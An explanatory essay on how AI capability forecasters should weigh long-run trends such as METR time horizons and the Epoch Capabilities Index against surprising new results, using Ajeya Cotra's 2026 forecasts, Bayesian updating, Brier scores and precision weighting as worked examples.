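# When AI forecasters should trust long-run trends and when new evidence should override them

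## What a capability forecast is built from

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Most forecasters start from a long-run trend, but some new models do not fit it. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra used such a trend on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to predict how long a software task the best AI model could handle at the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which performed far above the trend for that point in the year. By March, Cotra (2026) was calling her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

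She had a case for keeping her forecast unchanged, because the trend rested on six years of measurements and the new result on one model and a small number of very long tasks. Whether she was right to change it, and by how much, depends on what goes into a forecast.

### Priors, evidence and updating

A capability forecast states what AI systems will be able to do by a given date and how probable the forecaster thinks that is. Because it gives a date, people can eventually check it. For a quantity, forecasters usually give a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and a range around it. The forecast horizon is the time from when the forecast is made to its target date.

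A structural prior is a forecast based on slow-moving causes, such as the growth of computing power, or on past cases, such as electricity and other earlier technologies, before considering the latest results. The most common method is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it forward. Fresh evidence is a recent score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), or an observation of AI in real use, that the prior did not include. Evidence stops being fresh once forecasters include it in their priors. The Opus 4.6 result was fresh evidence in February 2026, but it is now among the data points for anyone drawing a trend line.

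A prior probability is the one a person holds before seeing some piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is the one they should hold afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress has sped up, and then a new model scores well above the old trend. Because single scores are noisy, she estimates that a score this high would turn up 60% of the time if progress had sped up and 20% of the time if it had not. In 100 such cases, progress would have sped up in 20, and 12 of those would produce a high score. It would not have sped up in the other 80, but 16 of those would produce a high score anyway. The speed-up would be real in 12 of the 28 cases with a high score, so her posterior should be about 43%.

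The score raised her probability from 20% to about 43%, so the old trend is still the better bet. That result depends on how confident she was beforehand and on how much likelier the score was under one hypothesis than under the other, which here was three times. If a high score had been equally likely under both, she should have stayed at 20%, however impressive it looked.

### Inputs, test scores and effects

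Forecasters apply this reasoning to different things. Some forecast inputs, meaning the computing power used to train AI models and the money spent on it. Others forecast test scores, and others forecast effects in the world, such as how much work AI takes over.

Effects are the hardest to define, because someone has to decide what would count. In her January list, Cotra gave a 10% chance to the near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. To make that checkable, she proposed a thought experiment that asks whether the leading AI company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired its entire technical staff. No one will run that experiment, so even a careful forecast of this kind has to be settled by judgement, unlike a forecast of a test score.

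Revenue is hard to classify because it is both an effect of capability and an input to it. Customers pay for models they find useful, and that money helps fund the next round of training.

Benchmark scores can fall short of a forecast while revenue exceeds it, as happened with Cotra's forecasts for 2025. In a December 2024 survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. She also expected AI companies' revenue to roughly triple, but by the survey's figures it grew almost sevenfold. She suspects that the survey's starting figure was too low, but correcting it would still leave her revenue forecast too low. A forecaster who had cut the revenue forecast in response to the disappointing scores would have made it less accurate.

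### The METR time horizon

The trend Cotra used comes from METR, a research nonprofit, and tracks the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's time horizon measure is meant to provide a single scale that stays useful as models improve. On an ordinary benchmark, the tasks are of roughly similar difficulty, so scores start near zero, climb, and reach a ceiling, after which the test can't distinguish between models. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the measure, says in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026) that people had previously compared the easy tests of 2017 with the hard tests of 2025 more or less by impression.

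Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started by assembling 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timing people on them. The shortest take seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. One nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and their timed attempts totaled 2,529 hours. When several people finished a task, the researchers took the geometric mean of their times so that one very slow person would not dominate. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.) For the 21 tasks without a usable human time, they estimated one.

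They then gave the same tasks to 13 AI models released from 2019 onwards, about eight attempts per task, and marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and the researchers fitted a curve to that decline for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the length of the task in human time. The researchers choose h and β for each model so that the curve matches its passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half for any β, so h is the time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

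The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less. These two figures imply a β of about 1. The same curve gives the model roughly a one-in-five chance of completing a four-hour task.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also differs between tasks of similar length, though readers often assume it has an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, attempted the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed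 on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic axis, where a steady rate of doubling makes a straight line. In March 2025 the line implied that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the method does not build in the straight line. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A METR update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported rapid improvement that was getting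 harder to measure.

The slope of that line is much more reliable than any one point on it. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model when Cotra made her January forecast, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warned readers to take those error bars literally. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If the researchers picked tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. Testing more models does not remove this shared error, but the error raises the whole line together and so has little effect on the slope.

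Some errors change the slope of a trend. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less (METR, 2026). An error like this makes growth look faster than it was, and it most affects the newest results, where forecasters look for signs that the trend has changed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI covers more than software tasks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and other fields into a single score for each model. The benchmark scores can't simply be averaged, because no model has taken every test and 60% on one test may be much harder to reach than 60% on another. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the models'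 ability and the tests' difficulty together.

Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a medium one, and model B has taken the medium test and a hard one. We can compare the models by their scores on the medium test, then use that comparison and B's score on the hard test to make a rough estimate of how A would do on the hard test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of all possible pairings, but the tests overlapped enough to link them all.

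The formula has the same S-shape as METR's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model whose capability equals it should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point gain in ECI can therefore look like steady progress or a leap, depending on the benchmark.

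Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences between scores are meaningful, and when the index launched, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the METR time horizon. But equal differences may not represent equal gains in capability, because the equal spacing comes from the modelling assumptions. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

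A larger assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot, and that they chose a single number for simplicity. Claude models did better than their ECI implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Still, ECI accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which is good agreement for two such different methods. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures come from test results, and a developer who tunes a model to do well on tests can inflate both.

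### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a forecaster's probabilities, and so to test how well they handle priors and evidence, is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

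In her January post, Cotra named five things she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, including organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and making a coherent four-minute video. She gave each a probability of about 80%. If exactly four come true, her average squared error will be (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Someone who had called all five certain would average 0.20, and someone who had given each 50% would average 0.25.

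That ordering follows from how the score is calculated. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters who exaggerate or hedge should expect a worse score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and Nguyen and Fithian use a set of proper scores to choose between ways of fitting METR's data. In small batches, however, luck can matter more than skill. If Cotra's 80% is exactly right and the five outcomes are independent, there is about a one in three chance that all five come true, and then the person who was certain of everything scores better than she does.

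### How far, and in which part

In February, Cotra had to decide how far to move a forecast, and which parts of it, when a result contradicted its structural prior. A good way of deciding would produce better scores over many such cases, and one correct hunch is not much evidence of that.

A trend forecast contains a current level, a growth rate, and a range of uncertainty around both. Suppose a new model lands at twice the value on the trend line. If this is a one-time jump and the growth rate is unchanged, the forecast for every later date doubles. If growth has sped up, the gap between the new forecast and the old one keeps widening. Starting from the same level, a quantity that doubles every four months is about 2.4 times as large after one year as one that doubles every seven months, and more than 14 times as large after three years. If the measurement was a fluke, neither the level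 nor the growth rate should change. One data point seldom shows which of these has happened, and a forecaster who cannot tell has reason to widen the range.

The result may also be evidence about test scores but little evidence about AI's effects. Cotra treated it that way in March on Planned Obsolescence, when she steeply raised her forecast for the software time horizon but left her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year at about 10%.

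## What a trend or a historical analogy assumes

Cotra's trend line gave her a growth rate for 2026 but no reason for the growth. Forecasters who rely on structural priors usually have reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Why a long trend deserves weight

One reason to trust a long-run trend in AI is that it has many causes. Thousands of people work on chips, training data, algorithms and software, and most of their improvements are small. Good and bad luck largely cancel out across these improvements, so the total moves more smoothly than its parts. For example, one company's failed training run barely affects the curve for the whole industry.

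Treating a trend as the sum of many small effects stops working when one contribution is large. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a type trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander sees a kink in METR's time horizons around the time of that release. A forecaster who attributed the old doubling rate to countless small effects had no reason to expect a kink.

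Companies also plan their inputs years ahead. A large data center opening in 2028 needs land, power and chips on order well before then, so outsiders can predict much of the next few years' computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counts computing trends and capital investment among the forecasting inputs that carry real predictive signal, partly because investors lose money when they are wrong. But companies can't order a better training algorithm, and they can cancel a planned data center if revenue disappoints.

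People who predicted the end of a steady trend have a poor record. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander collects some of their failures. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off in countries where they kept falling. Year after year, the World Energy Outlook projected that the growth of solar power would flatten, and it didn't.

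A list of failures can't show how often such predictions succeed, though, and some curves did flatten. Alexander himself gives the example of the airspeed record, which climbed as new types of engine replaced old ones that had reached their limits, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. World population's growth rate rose until the 1960s and has fallen since.

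### Input trends

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The amount of computation depends in turn on how much companies spend, how much computation a dollar buys and how long they let a training run go on. The yearly growth is therefore a product:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in run length × growth in algorithmic efficiency

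Astral Codex Ten reports Epoch AI estimates, based largely on data from 2020 to 2025, that training computation grew about 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The efficiency gain means that developers can reach the same performance with about a third of the computation needed a year earlier. Together, the two trends make effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year.

Chip supply may not support that rate for long. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Total capacity is the sum of past sales minus the chips that have worn out, so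 if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total has to fall towards that rate. The largest training runs could still grow faster for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips or running for longer, but both have limits.

The answer also depends on which input a forecaster counts. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

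Multiplying the factors assumes that they grow independently, and they may not. Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example using "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. It might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times the computation four times as efficient. If growth in computation slowed, some algorithmic progress would slow too, and effective compute would fall further behind the forecast than it would from the slowdown in computation alone. Davidson thinks this matters little for his own question, whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training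 runs change little in size over that time.

### Output trends

Forecasters can also extrapolate the results directly, without forecasting the inputs. At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was just under five hours. At the long-run doubling time of seven months, a horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year, which gives roughly 16 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra said the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent growth rate at about tenfold a year, which gives nearly 50 hours.

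Both forecasts extrapolate from measurements, and they differ threefold because they were fitted to different years. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. That falls between the two forecasts, but the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

The choice of years matters more here than some of the details of METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. Outsiders lack the data to check this. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. In an update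 to its task set, METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

An output trend also leaves out whatever AI can't yet do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI already does with some competence and poorly for other tasks. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do then. It contains no programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation, so a forecaster who perfectly extrapolated progress on every entry would still have missed most of what made AI important by 2025.

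Erdil finds the same mistake in a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The estimate starts from the 20% of work that language models might affect and assumes that automating it is profitable in 23% of cases, or 4.6% of all work. Costs for that work fall by about 15%, which raises its productivity by nearly 18%, and 18% of 4.6% is about 0.8%. The calculation is sound for better versions of 2023's language models, but it omits tasks that AI becomes able to do later.

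### Historical analogies

A forecaster with no trend to extrapolate can look at what happened with earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They use the term to contrast their view with the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

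Electricity shows why the comparison suggests slow effects. At first, most American factory owners who adopted it replaced the steam engine with one large motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. The motors worked well long before then, but it took time to reorganise the work, train people and replace buildings that still had years of use left.

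Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their analogy is therefore a prior about AI's effects, and a forecaster who uses it to predict low benchmark scores is applying it to the wrong quantity.

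The argument assumes that people will remain the slow step. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs. If it does, organisations could be rebuilt around AI without waiting for people to retrain, which was not possible with electric motors. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Cheaper AI should spread faster, although cheaper drug-discovery software does little to shorten clinical trials.

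### Biological anchors as a test case

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the most influential forecast built from structural priors. Enough time has passed to check its inputs.

She first asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could match people across most work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Nobody knew, so she based rough guesses on biology. Several started from the computation done by a human brain and varied with the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn, from seconds to years. Another, far larger, was the total computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She combined these guesses in a weighted average.

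She then projected how much effective compute developers could afford in each future year. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. She forecast the date when the affordable amount would reach the required amount, and her median fell in the 2050s.

Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation came close, and ignoring the length of training runs was a small omission. Her serious error was to assume that algorithmic progress would be about 30% a year, when Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, the threefold growth above. Her combined inputs imply that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of that shortfall.

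Compounding makes such an error very large over a long forecast horizon. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in her model at about twelve powers of ten. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes about 22 years to grow that much, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12. (Her model was more complicated than this, so the sum shows the size of the effect and doesn't reproduce her dates.)

Cotra took her figure for algorithms mainly from one study, which measured how much computation developers needed to match a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet. That requirement halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad AI than on a narrow, well-defined problem. Using the study's rate unchanged would have given a gain of 68% a year and closed just under a third of the gap. The rest of the error came from the study's evidence. Later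 research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers had already found most of the savings.

She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and mentioned this one in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and that using single values instead of ranges for such quantities had made her model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast had become by early 2026.

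Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such approach had appeared by early 2026, and that progress had followed computation much as she had assumed. The choice of anchors also mattered little, since her dates would barely have moved if she had kept only the most plausible one, a human brain learning tasks of hours to days.

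John Crox, another reviewer, put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model and got a median of 2030 for AGI, where Davidson had got 2043. Alexander takes this as evidence that the model's structure was sound and one number was wrong. He is probably right about the growth of computation, which people can now check. The AGI date is less certain, because 2030 hasn't arrived and agreement with other current forecasters adds little when many of them use the same data. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

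Other structural priors from the same period gave different dates. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls two other reports from Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra then worked. One implied much later dates than hers, and the other much earlier ones.

Erdil's 2025 calculation also starts from biology, but it makes the uncertainty explicit. He assumes that a brain's worth of computation is already affordable and that what is missing is an algorithm as good as the brain's. Finding one might take as little computation as developers have already used, which is between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, or as much as 10^45, his upper limit on what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten in that range. A thousandfold rise in cumulative computation by 2030 would cover three of the 15 to 19 powers, which makes the chance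 about 20%, and he halves it because the model may be wrong. He regards the resulting 10% as too low, since developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The even spread is a convention that no evidence supports, and a different spread would give a different answer.

### Exponential or S-curve

Every growth curve in a finite world eventually flattens. The usual model is the S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts like an exponential, is steepest at its midpoint (the inflection point) and then levels off at a ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that such a curve fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential.

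They took the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted this curve to their time horizons:

h = γ × σ(a·d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and a and b set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The fit's mean squared error was about 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

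That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which counts a miss by a factor of two equally whether the horizon is two seconds or two hours. An error measured in raw time depends almost entirely on the few newest models. The S-curve also has one more parameter, and they tested it on the same data they had used to fit it.

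The early part of an S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. Since σ(z) / e^z = 1 − σ(z), a logistic S-curve at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it started as, and at 25% of its ceiling it is 25% below. With errors as large as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, a forecaster can't detect the bend until the curve has risen much of the way to its ceiling, and until then the fitted ceiling depends mostly on noise in the last few points.

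The fit made a testable prediction. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection date with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, so a curve passing close to it has a ceiling below about four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, was already higher than that. Its interval was too wide for Opus 4.5 to refute the curve alone, but later models did. Astral Codex Ten shows the first release after the paper far above the paper's projection, and the 27 hours that METR reported in November is about six times the ceiling.

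Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The language-model curve had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so only results after that date could distinguish the two. Those results were evidence against a plateau. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, shorter than that of METR's original exponential. On Epoch AI's broader index, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, also above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

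Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Part of their argument holds even though the fits failed. If one new technique produced the recent growth, anyone who expects that growth to last is assuming that more such techniques will follow.

Alexander replies that a forecaster can know a curve must bend without knowing when. For a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes, he suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has run for t years has a t / (t + s) chance of surviving another s years. If we date the current era of AI from 2019, it has lasted seven years, so it has an even chance of lasting seven more and a 22% chance of changing within two.

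The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and he says METR's curve did so in about 2024. With that starting date, the rule gives an even chance of another change within two years. It doesn't predict the direction of the change, so part of that chance is for faster growth.

### What a forecaster has to know about the causes

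Lindy's law is for forecasters who know only how long a trend has lasted. Epidemiologists can do better when they forecast an outbreak, because they can estimate how fast the disease spreads and how many people are left to catch it. AI forecasters have good information on what data centers cost and how many are coming. They know less about how long researchers will keep finding new kinds of training data, and very little about why adding computation improves models so reliably.

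Forecasters benefit most from knowing which factor is driving growth now and how much further it can increase. *METR Time Horizons* applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that produces reasoning models. A company that uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold within a year by reassigning chips it already owns. Once the share reaches half, the company can at most double it before having to wait for new chips. The post therefore predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures showed no slowdown yet, and the prediction still has a year to run. In the meantime, people can monitor the share of computation going to reinforcement learning, whereas a fitted S-curve doesn't identify anything like this to monitor.

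A forecaster also has to ask whether the causes behind the old data still apply. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models intensively. A trend fitted to those fields may not hold for work that can't be checked this way.

AI itself may now be one of the causes of AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Growth rates measured between 2020 and 2025 include almost none of that effect, so a forecaster who accepts the estimate has to add it to the trend separately.

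## How far one new result should move a forecast

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon, the length of the longest software task it could handle, of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, in February 2026. Growth at METR's long-run rate would have raised the leading model's time horizon to about 6.4 hours by then, and growth at the faster rate METR had measured since 2023 would have raised it to about 7.5, so seven hours is a fair reading of the trend. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours. Statisticians have a standard way of combining two such estimates.

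### Weighting by precision

The method weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance (the square of its standard deviation). For a prior and a single measurement, it gives

estimate = (1 − w) × prior + w × measurement

w = s_p² / (s_p² + s_m²)

s_p is the standard deviation of the prior, or roughly how far off the forecaster expects the prior to be, and s_m is the same for the measurement. The precision weight w is the measurement's share of the total precision. If the prior and the measurement are equally uncertain, w is one half and the estimate is midway between them. If the measurement's standard deviation is twice the prior's, its variance is four times as large, so w is one fifth.

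Time horizons grow by doubling and their errors are multiplicative, so the calculation works best in doublings (base-2 logarithms). Twelve hours is 0.78 doublings above seven. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.64 doublings wide. A normal distribution's 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so s_m is about 0.93. If the prior has a standard deviation of half a doubling, its 95% range is about 3.5 to 14 hours, and the new result gets a weight of w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.86) = 0.22. The estimate then moves up by 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17 doublings, to about 8 hours.

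A measurement about 70% above the trend therefore raises the estimate by only about 13%. The measurement wasn't very surprising, because if both standard deviations are right, nearly one in four should be at least this far above the trend.

The calculation treats the measurement's errors as symmetrical, but METR's interval extends 1.2 doublings below twelve hours and 2.5 above. The upper side is longer because there are too few tasks hard enough to stop the model. That shortage creates uncertainty about whether the true figure might be 30 or 60 hours, but very little about whether it might be seven. Taking the standard deviation from the lower side alone gives 0.60 doublings, which raises the weight on the new result to 0.41 and the estimate to 8.7 hours.

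The formula also assumes that the errors in the prior and the measurement are unrelated, which is not quite true here. METR used largely the same tasks to measure Opus 4.6 and the earlier models that define the trend, so the gap between the two numbers is more reliable than either one. Accounting for the shared error would raise the weight further, by an amount that depends on how much of the error is shared.

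A third assumption is that the forecaster knows both standard deviations. The formula then always makes her more certain, even when the two numbers are far apart. In this case the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.44. In practice, a large miss is also a reason to suspect the prior was too narrow.

### How wide the prior should be

The answer depends heavily on the half a doubling, which was only a supposition. This is how the estimate changes with other values:

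| Standard deviation of the prior (doublings) | 95% range of the prior | Weight on the new result | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 to 10 hours | 0.07 | 7.3 hours |
| 0.5 | 3.5 to 14 hours | 0.22 | 7.9 hours |
| 1 | 1.8 to 27 hours | 0.54 | 9.4 hours |
| 2 | 0.5 to 106 hours | 0.82 | 10.9 hours |

Cotra's forecasts suggest which row is reasonable. On 14 January she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. That range implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings for a date almost a year away. Uncertainty should be smaller over two and a half months, so half a doubling is not overconfident for someone who believed the January forecast. Someone who suspected that the causes of the trend had changed, for example because companies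 were rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, had reason to use the third row.

A forecaster can hold a narrow prior on one quantity and a wide one on another. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. That range implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 doublings. Revenue figures have errors too, and the two she had seen for 2024, about $4.5 billion and about $6.4 billion, were half a doubling apart. Even with an error of that size, a new revenue figure would get a weight of almost 0.9 against a prior that wide. A surprising revenue report should therefore move her revenue forecast most of the way to the reported figure, but a surprising time horizon should move her time-horizon forecast much less.

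### Several results at once

A run of high scores is harder to explain as luck than a single one. In the earlier example, one score that was three times as likely under a speed-up raised a forecaster's probability from 20% to 43%. A second such score with unrelated errors triples the odds again and raises her probability to 69%, and a third raises it to 87%. People tend to miss this cumulative effect. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* describes how people can fail to recognise that two weak signals of a rare event add up to strong evidence for it. A forecaster who dismisses each above-trend model as inconclusive can stay at 20% indefinitely.

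The same holds for precision weights, because averaging n independent measurements divides the error variance by n. Suppose three models in a row had each come in 0.78 doublings above the trend, with the same error as Opus 4.6. If their errors were unrelated, their average would get a weight of 0.47, and the estimated level in February would rise from seven hours to about 9.0.

Their errors are related, though. Shared error adds a part to the variance that doesn't shrink:

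variance of the average = c² + s² / n

where c is the standard deviation of the error that all the measurements have in common and s is that of the error peculiar to each. If half of the variance is shared, the three models raise the estimate only to about 8.2 hours, and no number of further models could raise it past 8.5. Election forecasters run into the same limit when many polls miss in the same direction.

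In METR's data, much of the error that models share comes from the longest tasks. Recent models succeed at nearly everything else, so their horizons depend heavily on those tasks, and METR had estimated rather than measured the human times for most of them. If the estimates are too long, every leading model looks better than it is, while older models are barely affected because they fail the long tasks anyway. Progress then appears to speed up, and testing more models on the same tasks repeats the error.

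METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in late January 2026, shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a result. METR retested some of the same models after expanding its task set from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs. Because older models' horizons tended to fall and newer ones' to rise, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

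An above-trend result from a different kind of test should therefore move a forecast more than one from another model on the same tasks. For Cotra, Epoch AI's index would be a better second source than a second METR score, though not a fully independent one.

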